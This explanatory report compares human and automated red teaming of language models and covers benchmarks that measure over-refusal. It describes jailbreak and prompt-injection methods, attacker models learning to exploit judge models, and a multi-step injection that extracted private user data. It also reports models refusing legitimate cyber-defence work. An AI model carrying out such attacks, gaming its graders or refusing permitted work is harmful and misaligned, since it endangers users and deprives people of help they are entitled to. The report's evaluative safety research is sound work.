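Another approach is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a high reward over many attempts. Padmakumar and colleagues begin with a goal in plain language, such as getting the target to write malware. A large model then writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for the judge. The attacker trains on more than 36,000 such inputs. Training raised its average success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained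 on, but only from 21% to 29% on goals it had not seen. A customer with an unusual concern therefore can't assume that a vendor's trained attacker will be good at testing it.

Finally, people can sort what an attacking model finds and follow up the promising cases. A single engagement can use several of these arrangements. For example, the four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI mixed expert and automated methods.

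### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Reinforcement learning tends to produce an attacker that relies on one kind of attack. If the reward depends only on success, the thousandth use of a jailbreak earns as much as the first, while a new attack may earn nothing. The attacker settles on whatever worked early and repeats it with small changes, so a developer who receives 10,000 such attacks has learned of one weakness. A model without that training, when asked for varied attacks, produces more variety, but the attacks often fail. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes automated red teamers as tending either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that don't work.

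The remedy that Beutel and colleagues developed was to pay the attacker for novelty as well. In a simplified form, the reward is

$$R = S \times (1 - m)$$

where $S$ is the judge's success score, from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the new attack's similarity to whichever earlier attack it most resembles. An exact copy has a similarity of 1 and earns nothing. The first attack has no predecessor, so it earns its success score.

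Suppose an attacker is testing a homework tutor that must not give finished answers. It makes three attempts, with these invented scores:

| Attempt | Success, $S$ | Similarity, $m$ | Reward for success alone | Reward with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a play in which a teacher reads out the solution | 0.9 | None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2. Ask for a television script in which a teacher reads out the solution | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
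| 3. Submit a wrong solution and ask for corrections | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

If the reward depends only on success, the attacker does best by writing scripts forever. With the novelty term, the corrections get more than ten times as much reward as the second script, although they work less often. The reward multiplies success by novelty, so an attack that never succeeds gets nothing. If it added them instead, the attacker could keep getting reward for strings of random words, which are new every time.

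The full reward has two more factors. One keeps the first attack in each sequence close to an example written for its goal, which stops the attacker from reverting to the same subject. The other penalises length, because the attacker had been padding its prompts with arbitrary text, which made them look original.

Beutel and colleagues also measured the similarity of attacks differently. Software usually compares texts by turning each into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two attacks on different subjects look different even if they use the same trick. For example, a satirical article about theft and one about fraud would both count as new. They therefore removed the part of each list that represented the attack's goal and compared the rest, which mostly reflected style and tactics.

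Each attacker had ten attempts per goal against GPT-4 Turbo, and the results are averages over three training runs. On the diversity scales below, 0 means all the attacks are the same.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained to attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with varied goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
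| Trained with varied goals, examples and a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were far more varied, which makes it worthwhile for a developer looking for different weaknesses. However, the success rates overstate how well it worked, because they count any answer that OpenAI's moderation model flagged as harmful. When the researchers checked whether the target had produced the specific harm named in the goal, the two attackers rewarded for novelty succeeded about 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to ignore their instructions and provoke any answer the moderation model would flag.

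Novelty rewards are also unreliable. *DiveR-CT* (2024) found that rewards based on the history of past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term, some runs produced attackers that were both more varied and more successful, while others collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Diversity scores can also mislead. Beutel and colleagues tested an earlier novelty method whose attacks scored as fairly diverse but looked much alike to a human reader.

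### Defenders that learn

By 2026 OpenAI was getting variety in another way, by training GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and a collection of defender models learn at the same time. GPT-Red gets a reward when it causes a failure. The defenders get theirs for resisting the attack and completing their assigned task, so they can't win by refusing everything. In the homework example, the tutor would soon learn to spot the play and the television script. Those attacks' success score might drop from 0.9 to 0.1, and the attacker would have to try something else. OpenAI credits this pressure for GPT-Red's stronger and more diverse attacks, and describes no separate reward for novelty.

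Most of the tasks OpenAI gives GPT-Red involve prompt injection. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a success. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacks the largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, with direct prompt injections (those that come from the user), about one in 2,000 succeeds, but OpenAI trained the model to resist this attacker.

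A later set of jailbreak tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), addresses this problem. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data. If Astra had only learned to recognise the habits of the attackers used in its training, it should have done much worse on that half. Astra refused at high rates across these tests, which OpenAI takes as a sign that its training works more generally.

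OpenAI runs a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the search took more than 700,000 GPU hours and used reinforcement learning among other techniques. The company tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks, and after repairs it completed none. The last figure applies only to that jailbreak, and testers at UK AISI found others in the same product, often within hours.

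### ARES and the expert's time

Biology offers an example of how humans and models can divide the work when expert testers are scarce. Faculty, a British AI company, built the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System (ARES) with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and funding from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. In *Beyond manual red teaming*, Clarke (2026), Faculty's head of AI safety and security, explains that an expert may get as little as ten hours to explore a whole domain of misuse, and spends much of that time thinking up questions and pursuing conversations that lead nowhere. Two experts who start from the same question can also have very different conversations with a model, which makes models hard to compare.

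ARES is meant to remove the bottlenecks of writing many varied opening questions and choosing which conversations an expert should review. The expert names a topic, and one component writes opening questions about it. A second plays the red teamer in a multi-turn conversation with the target model. A third scores the conversation on six criteria, including accuracy, detail, scale of harm and how willingly the model helped, and cites passages to support its scores. A fourth generates new questions from those that led to the riskiest conversations and runs the cycle again.

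The expert can then sort the conversations by score, open one at any message and take over from the machine. If an automated exchange ends just as the target starts to reveal something, the expert can return to that point and ask a better question.

Seven SecureBio experts tested two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using ARES and an ordinary chat window. They generated hundreds of conversations with ARES. In the chat window they had a median of five per session, although some ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES. The increase was most consistent for willingness, and some of the other increases were not statistically significant. Part of the difference may be due to the number of conversations, since someone who sees hundreds is more likely to find a compliant answer than someone who sees five.

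The participants still preferred to work by hand when a line of questioning needed creativity or fine biological judgement, and their trust in the automated scores was mixed. Clarke expects experts to spend less time producing conversations and more time interpreting them, which would make analysis the new bottleneck. Faculty has not yet shown whether ARES works on models with strong safeguards, or whether feeding back the high-scoring questions reliably produces better ones. Without that improvement, the loop would be little more than a fast way to ask many questions.

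### Turning human findings into automated tests

Human campaigns are expensive, and their results apply to the model as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI therefore tries to turn the results into tests it can rerun. Testers first record what they find. Ahmad and colleagues describe a standard entry with the prompt, the response, the type of risk, its severity and the reasons for that rating.

OpenAI then decides whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the response violates it. Some findings fall outside every policy, so the company has to write a new rule or decide how the model should behave. An automated judge can grade the behaviour only after that, because it needs a rule to apply.

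Human testers of DALL-E 3 found safety gaps involving misleading images, self-harm and sexually explicit content. OpenAI built an automated test for some of these areas by expanding the testers' prompts. A language model rewrites each user's request before passing it to DALL-E 3, so the test examined that step. Before any image was generated, a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it sufficiently.

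Tests based on red teamers' findings sometimes look quite different from the original finding. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then measured whether one model could encode a passage and another could recover it. Testers of the voice model GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built a test that detects any departure from the assistant's intended voice, so it would also catch an imitation of someone other than the user.

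More recently, OpenAI has automated human attack methods as well as individual prompts. Its multi-turn jailbreak tests use attackers that are derived from internal red teaming exercises and change their approach in response to the target's answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also retests each new model against earlier jailbreaks, then runs new rounds with its latest attackers.

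However, old attacks distort comparisons between models. OpenAI notes that its fixed prompts were written to defeat earlier models, so those models are bound to score badly. On its cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of that gap could come from the choice of prompts. A fair comparison would also include attacks developed against Astra.

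### Where attacker models fall short

Beutel and colleagues warn that a trained attacker can earn its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the judge model instead of the target. This is worse than ordinary grading error because training rewards the attacker for finding the judge's mistakes, which makes them more frequent. If the judge can't tell a working laboratory method from a plausible but useless one, the attacker will learn to elicit both.

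Judging whether an attack succeeded is hardest in the fields where developers most want a reliable answer. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human graders, but recognising a real violation of some of their goals takes specialist knowledge, so they used a judge model for the familiar goals and programmed detectors for the new ones. The detectors look for particular patterns and can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. OpenAI could check its cyber jailbreak by counting completed tasks, but nobody can safely test instructions for making a pathogen by carrying them out, so experts still have to read the model's answers.

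Much of the published work also depends on English. Padmakumar and colleagues did not specifically train or test their attacker in other languages, although it sometimes switched languages to disguise its attacks. Hu and colleagues designed their measure of coverage for eight languages, but they could measure how closely attacks resembled real users' writing only in English, because all their sample user prompts were in English. A vendor that promises automated testing in dozens of languages needs separate evidence that its attacker and judge work in each one.

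Automated attacks may also look unlike anything a person would type. Some methods change a prompt symbol by symbol and produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues make their attacks read more like ordinary writing by blending the attacker with a second model trained on real users' prompts. The more influence the second model has, the fewer attacks succeed. The researchers suggest that developers should favour realism when estimating how often a product will fail in normal use, and coverage when looking for unknown risks.

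Their sample came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by chatbot users, most of whom presumably had no harmful purpose. A high realism score therefore means an attack reads like ordinary chat, which may not be how a determined attacker writes. Criminals can also run search software or copy gibberish strings that others have found, so unnatural attacks belong in a security test, even though their success rate is a poor guide to what ordinary users will see.

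## Experiments comparing human and automated attackers

Vendors sell human red teaming and attacker models together, arguing that the combination finds weaknesses that neither finds alone. A direct test would give the same target and equal budgets to three teams: people, attacker models, and people using attacker models. It would also compare what each team found, because success rates don't show how much the findings overlap. If people break 60 of 100 tasks and a model breaks 40, the two together could have broken as few as 60 or as many as 100. None of the experiments below ran all three teams on equal budgets, and most compared only success rates.

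### Scale AI's experiment of 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that found human attackers did better than automated ones. It came from Scale AI, a company that sells human red teaming. The study tested the company's red teamers and six published automated attacks against four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Both tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. For each behaviour, a red teamer had up to 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window. If the attempt only partly worked, or a reviewer rejected it, a colleague could start afresh, with up to three people trying each behaviour. The automated attacks ran at their default settings. In the table, the combined figure counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks broke it.

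| Defence | People | Automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal activity | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT, which also works on internal activity | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet, a closed product from Gray Swan | 70.4% | 0% in its developers' own tests | 0% in the same tests |

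Automated attacks had already broken DERTA but had little success against the other three defenses. The experiment can't show that people attack better than software, though, because both the type of attacker and the number of messages varied. Every automated attack was a single prompt, whereas about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one message. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

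Li and colleagues also say that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and that a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. A successful human attack took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. At the $50 to $111 an hour that red teaming jobs now advertise, that is roughly $10 to $32 of labour per success, not counting failed attempts and reviewers.

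LAT withstood automated attacks about as well as RR, and Cygnet withstood them better, yet people broke both more easily than RR. A developer who chose among these defences by automated score would therefore have picked one that was weaker against human attackers. This difference in ranking doesn't depend on human and automated attackers having equal budgets.

Scale's red teamers also attacked a model trained with unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case of biology. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to make progress in 30 minutes, so Scale removed the 30-minute limit and let them work for a total of 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their rate against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that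 attackers need expertise in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge.

Scale released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. It labelled each with one of seven tactics it had identified over dozens of commercial engagements. Li and colleagues suggested that others could train attacker models on the conversations to automate the tactics people had used.

Automated attackers have since become able to attack over several messages. *OpenRT* (2026) found that fixed, single-prompt attacks often succeeded less than 20% of the time against leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some adaptive multi-turn methods succeeded more than 90% of the time, even against advanced models. Much of the gap that Scale measured in 2024 may therefore have come from the number of messages rather than from whether a human or a model wrote them.

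### Contests and practice platforms

In a fairer comparison, both sides could revise their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, compared entrants in a public contest with an automated search on 29 prompt injection scenarios. The contest drew over 500 people and paid the winner $8,000. In the search, a language model rewrote earlier attempts based on their scores, using up to 800 queries per scenario. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

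The humans' 100% success rate pools everyone's attempts. If each of 100 people had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The automated search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would improve its results a lot.

Individuals did much worse than the crowd. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so even the individual scores are rough. The search also had more information than the entrants, who didn't know which defences they faced. Against some defences, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

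The human contestants together broke all 29 scenarios, so the automated search broke none that they had missed. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks. For a customer who could hire hundreds of contestants, adding the software would not have broken any more scenarios. The best individual contestant missed about a quarter of the scenarios, and the search might have broken some of those for a customer who hired only that person.

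By contrast, data from Dreadnode, a company that makes automated red teaming software, favour automation. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, Dreadnode's practice platform. Most of its 30 challenges involve getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

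Mulla and colleagues did not assign users to a method, and their way of sorting sessions favours automation. They classed sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Anyone who tried a few prompts and lost interest counted as a manual failure, while the automated group was largely people determined enough to write a script. Successful automated sessions took far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8 for manual ones. Successful manual users needed a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated users 11.6, although people rarely automate a challenge they can solve in a minute.

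Crucible users who mixed manual and automated sessions on the same challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. This is weak evidence against the vendors' claim, since people who get stuck with one method are the most likely to try the other. The best evidence that software can find what people miss comes from a single challenge, "deeptweak", which nine of about 16 users solved with automation and none of about 17 solved by hand.

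### OpenAI's trained attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI published a result that favoured software far more strongly. It tested GPT-Red, the attacker it trains through self-play, on scenarios from a late 2025 prompt injection contest, whose goals and settings differed from those in GPT-Red's training. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

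OpenAI's 13% success rate for people and the 100% reported by Nasr and colleagues probably measure different things. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people eventually broke all 29 scenarios, but fewer than 15% of individual submissions succeeded against most models. OpenAI's figure also looks like a success rate per submission, because GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched it when allowed to write only one attack. GPT-5.5 did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red also practises on the target before submitting its final attack, so some of its lead over people may reflect the number of tries behind each result.

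The comparison leaves out the computing power used to train GPT-Red, which was about as much as OpenAI used in some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI describes the result as the largest safety training run anyone has documented. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI keeps the attacker in-house, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Still, even an ordinary 2026 model matched the human rate with one attempt, which suggests that writing routine prompt injections no longer requires a person.

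The human comparison covers only prompt injection, where software can check whether the agent took the forbidden action. It doesn't show that GPT-Red would beat a biologist at extracting dangerous biological information. OpenAI's separate automated search for universal jailbreaks missed some that testers at UK AISI found. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because those testers started later and may have used their own software. Still, it suggests that skilled outsiders can find weaknesses that a very large automated search misses.

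### Hours and dollars

Automated red teaming is clearly cheaper per attack, but the case for it often rests on saved labour, which is harder to demonstrate. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), Dreadnode tested its own product on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. The product is an agent that plans and runs attacks after an operator describes the goals in plain language. It ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85% and say the agent cuts weeks of work to hours.

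The 85% figure overstates the result. It corresponds to 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but the same results list 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. That leaves 152 findings, exactly the number graded low severity, so the 85% appears to include refusals. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged them, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Llama Scout was also an easy target, since undisguised attacks succeeded 80% of the time by the same generous count.

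No human team attempted the same 68 goals, so the study doesn't measure how much time the agent saved. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that they would need expert operators as a baseline to judge how well the agent chooses its attacks. They also expect a full engagement to take days, not three hours. The agent does seem to spare operators from connecting attack methods, disguises and scoring tools by hand. But it chose from a library of more than 45 attack strategies, many of which people had published earlier, so "no human-written code" describes only the operator's work on the day.

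In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), generating automated attacks on AI agents with DeepSeek-V4-pro cost an average of no more than $0.10 per successful attack. That is about a hundredth of the lowest labour cost implied by Scale's 2024 experiment. The targets and goals differ too much for an exact ratio, and the $0.10 covers only writing the attacks, but these differences are unlikely to close the gap. It would be more useful to compare the cost of finding something new.

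*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) proposes measuring the chance of a jailbreak within a fixed budget and how soon it occurs, which is better than reporting a success rate alone. Comparisons of people and software could show where each gives better value if they counted wages and computing costs against the same budget. For instance, software might break more tasks with the first $100, while people might break more of the tasks that remain after $10,000.

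### How instructions change the result

The human and automated attackers in these experiments also worked from different instructions, which alone can change results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including ones run by Anthropic, Gray Swan and UK AISI. They rewrote each set to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same attacker model then used every version to attack five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks. A judge model scored 20,812 usable responses.

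| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of attacks | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Description of the target harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% specific |

The last row does not show how much the results differed between subjects. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%, perhaps because naming a poison makes the harm easier to detect. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often across the five targets. A vendor that tests every subject with the same style of instruction could easily miss violations in some of them.

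The study had no human participants, so it shows how wording affects an attacker model, and people may react differently. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may cause the attacker model to refuse, a problem that a human red teamer wouldn't have. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the number of attacks implies, because those features came with the original five sets of instructions. Something else about the sets that contained examples might explain their success. A replication with a frontier model as the attacker gave the same overall pattern.

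Differences of four to seven points are too small to explain Scale's results, in which people led the combined automated attacks by about 20 to 65 points on the three defences tested against both. But these differences are about as large as the best contestant's six-point lead over the search in the study by Nasr and colleagues. When a vendor reports a small advantage for one kind of attacker, a customer should ask to see each side's instructions.

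### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Experiments mostly count successful attacks on predefined tasks, but much of a red team's work is deciding what to test. The fullest account of that work is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's own red team. The team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, an open-source tool that varies prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers. Automation let the team cover more risks and repeat attacks often enough to estimate their success rates.

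Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that several red-teaming tasks still need people. A judge model can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but they found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, so they brought in experts. They also want people who know a culture to decide what counts as harmful in it. In one operation, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. The testers had to judge whether a reply might hurt the person reading it, rather than try to extract forbidden output.

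Another operation shows why attackers with a high success rate against a model may still miss the worst problem in a product. The testers used prompt injections in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. They used another injection to make the application generate a script that called those functions, then ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the injections by hand, and each step depended on what the previous one had revealed about the system.

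These are one company's observations up to October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many findings came from people and how many from PyRIT, or report how an automated attacker would have performed on the same products. An agent in 2026 might well be able to carry out the three-step attack. Their point about expert judgement holds up better, since attacker models still depend on judges that are unreliable on specialist answers.

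### Dividing the work

The evidence favours running automated attacks first. Automated attackers are cheap, and by 2026 they could hold conversations and write prompt injections about as well as typical human contestants. Paying experts to write variations on familiar jailbreaks makes little sense unless the automated attacker performs badly in the language or subject being tested.

People are most valuable once the software stops finding anything new. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) hints at what they contribute. It collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bounty programme or at the British and American government institutes. The researchers turned each jailbreak into a template that a program could apply to any request without a language model. This shows how one person's discovery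 can become an automated test that takes little compute. The researchers chose the 28 for variety, so the mix doesn't measure whether people or software find more jailbreaks.

The claim that human experts and attacking models work better together than either does alone remains mostly untested. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a controlled study in the neighbouring field of penetration testing, comes closer to the right design. It compared testing with and without a language model, using 40 participants in 20 matched pairs. A similar study of jailbreaking would also need a condition in which a model works alone.

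Most of the comparisons also came from organisations with something to sell or promote, and each of these favoured the organisation's own method. Scale found that people did better, Dreadnode found that automation did, and OpenAI found that its own attacker did. The study by Nasr and colleagues had authors from three competing developers, but also from HackAPrompt, whose staff organised the human contest. Vendors could supply better evidence from their ordinary work by recording whether a person or an automated attacker found each weakness first, whether the other also found it, and how many hours and how much computing each used.

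## Paired prompt sets that measure over-refusal

Testers can compare attackers by counting successful attacks, but to compare the models under attack they also need to count how often each model refuses harmless requests. This is because a model can lower its violation rate either by getting better at recognising harmful requests or by refusing more of everything. If two models each produce violations on 5% of a set of adversarial prompts, but one answers 98% of harmless questions on the same subjects and the other only 60%, the second is far less useful.

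A benign counterpart is a harmless prompt that matches an adversarial one in topic and wording. Testers use these prompts to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The match matters because a model that answers every question about cooking may still refuse anything that mentions poison, and a general set of harmless prompts would not reveal this. An early set, XSTest, contains 450 prompts and pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks the set as saturated on its *XSTest* page, meaning that models do too well on it for the scores to separate them.

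### How FORTRESS works

Scale AI published *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025 to test models on threats to national security and public safety. It contains 500 adversarial prompts, each with a benign counterpart and its own scoring rubric. The adversarial prompts cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (180 prompts), political violence and terrorism (132), and crimes such as fraud and trafficking (188). Knight and colleagues left out offensive hacking, partly because they could not find objective risk thresholds for an automated judge to apply.

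A small group of Scale's red teamers wrote the prompts in less than four weeks. They made about a fifth of their attempts on models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the remaining fifth on models from a mix of other developers, so that the prompts would not be tuned mainly to beat one developer's models. Scale paid them $28 to $31 an hour, well below the rates in the job advertisements described earlier. Their backgrounds ranged from medicine and computer science to journalism and German philology. They were experts in red teaming, but Knight and colleagues concede that the red teamers lacked the specialist knowledge of real attackers.

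One adversarial prompt is a request for a present-day version of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, with an account of how the thieves defeat modern security. Its benign counterpart is a request for the history of the robbery, which is easy to answer because it drops both the dangerous detail and the invented story. A model that refuses the benign prompt is avoiding the subject altogether. The pair would not detect narrower over-refusal, such as refusing to write a harmless short story about a robbery or to answer a shopkeeper's question about alarms.

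For each adversarial prompt, the writers also drew up a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it names specific ingredients for an explosive. The questions should pick out only material that helps a criminal more than easily available sources would. Three judge models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority decides. If the majority answers yes to two of five questions, the response gets a harm score of 40. The average risk score is the mean harm score over all the adversarial prompts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of benign prompts that the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

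An average risk score is therefore different from an attack success rate. A model could score 40 by complying fully with 40% of the prompts and refusing the rest, or by giving a partly harmful answer to every prompt. The judges agreed with human graders 89% of the time, but this figure slightly overstates their agreement because Scale had already discarded the 60 rubrics on which people and judges agreed least.

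### The models at each extreme

Knight and colleagues tested 26 models released between May 2024 and spring 2025. Lower is better on both scores.

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o3 | 17.2 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 19.6 | 4.0 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, with extended thinking | 26.5 | 1.7 |
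| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later version | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models and would look like the best if only violations were measured, but it also had the highest over-refusal score, refusing 109 of the 500 benign prompts. DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score and the lowest over-refusal score, with three refusals. The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek R1's over-refusal score as 0.06, which must be an error, since that would be a third of one refusal.

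Across all the models, those with lower risk scores tended to have higher over-refusal scores. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, for example, over-refusal fell from 21.8 to 3.8 and risk nearly tripled. But Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking had half the risk score of 3.7 and refused almost exactly as many benign prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused slightly more benign prompts than Sonnet 4 and had three times its risk score. A developer can therefore improve one score without worsening the other, and a high over-refusal score doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to attack.

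Small differences in over-refusal mean little, partly because a gap of one percentage point is only five prompts. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was right about 95% of the time when Scale checked it against known answers, and a 5% error rate would be large compared with scores this low. But it probably mislabeled few answers to the benign prompts as refusals, because it counted only three refusals among DeepSeek R1's 500 answers.

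### Newer models, with half the score missing

Developers have since replaced all the models in the table. The live ranking, Scale AI's *Fortress*, now uses more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, some of them private so that developers can't train on them. In early December 2026 it listed risk scores of 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 14.2 for Gemini 4 Neon and 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error overlap, so the three are effectively tied. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 18.7 and 21.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious model of the earlier group, scores 13.0 on the same ranking, so the leading models of 2026 are about as hard to attack with these prompts as it was. The later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 61.7, so Google's models have improved greatly.

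Scale AI's table of paired scores has not changed since September 2025 and lists only older models, so it doesn't show how often newer ones refuse harmless requests. Gemini 4 Neon would get the same risk score whether it had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or refused one harmless request in five, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

The ranking's treatment of blocked prompts makes this worse. When a developer's filter blocks a prompt, Scale assigns a harm score of 0 if the prompt is adversarial and does not count a refusal if it is benign. A product that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect 0 on both scores, which the benign counterparts were meant to prevent. Scale could fix this by counting blocked benign prompts as refusals, since the two are much the same to a user.

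### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Hacking, which FORTRESS leaves out, draws the strongest complaints about over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem using 2,390 real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

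The models most often refused requests about system hardening (tightening a system's settings), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%. They refused 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities, 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, and none for log analysis.

The wording of a request made a large difference:

| Feature of the request | Refused when present | Refused when absent |
|---|---|---|
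| Attack terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A sign of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A sign of authorisation, among requests with attack terms | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Models refused students who explained that they were allowed to do the work almost twice as often as those who gave no explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who also make them, or that a justification marks the request as sensitive. When the researchers had a model rewrite the prompts to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In a blog post on the same data, Campbell adds that models seemed slightly more likely to help when a prompt described damage already under way, unless it also contained attack terms or claims of authority.

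The most striking figure, the 50% refusal rate, rests on very little data. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack terms and that about ten of those also mentioned authorisation, so the models refused roughly five. In the rewriting experiment, chance could explain some of the drop, because models vary from one answer to the next and Campbell and colleagues report no run in which they sent the original prompts again unchanged.

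Attack terms can't fully explain the refusals either. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and measured how often each one ranked a refused prompt above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or claims of authority scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to avoid requests that are close in meaning to hacking, and defenders have to make such requests in their work.

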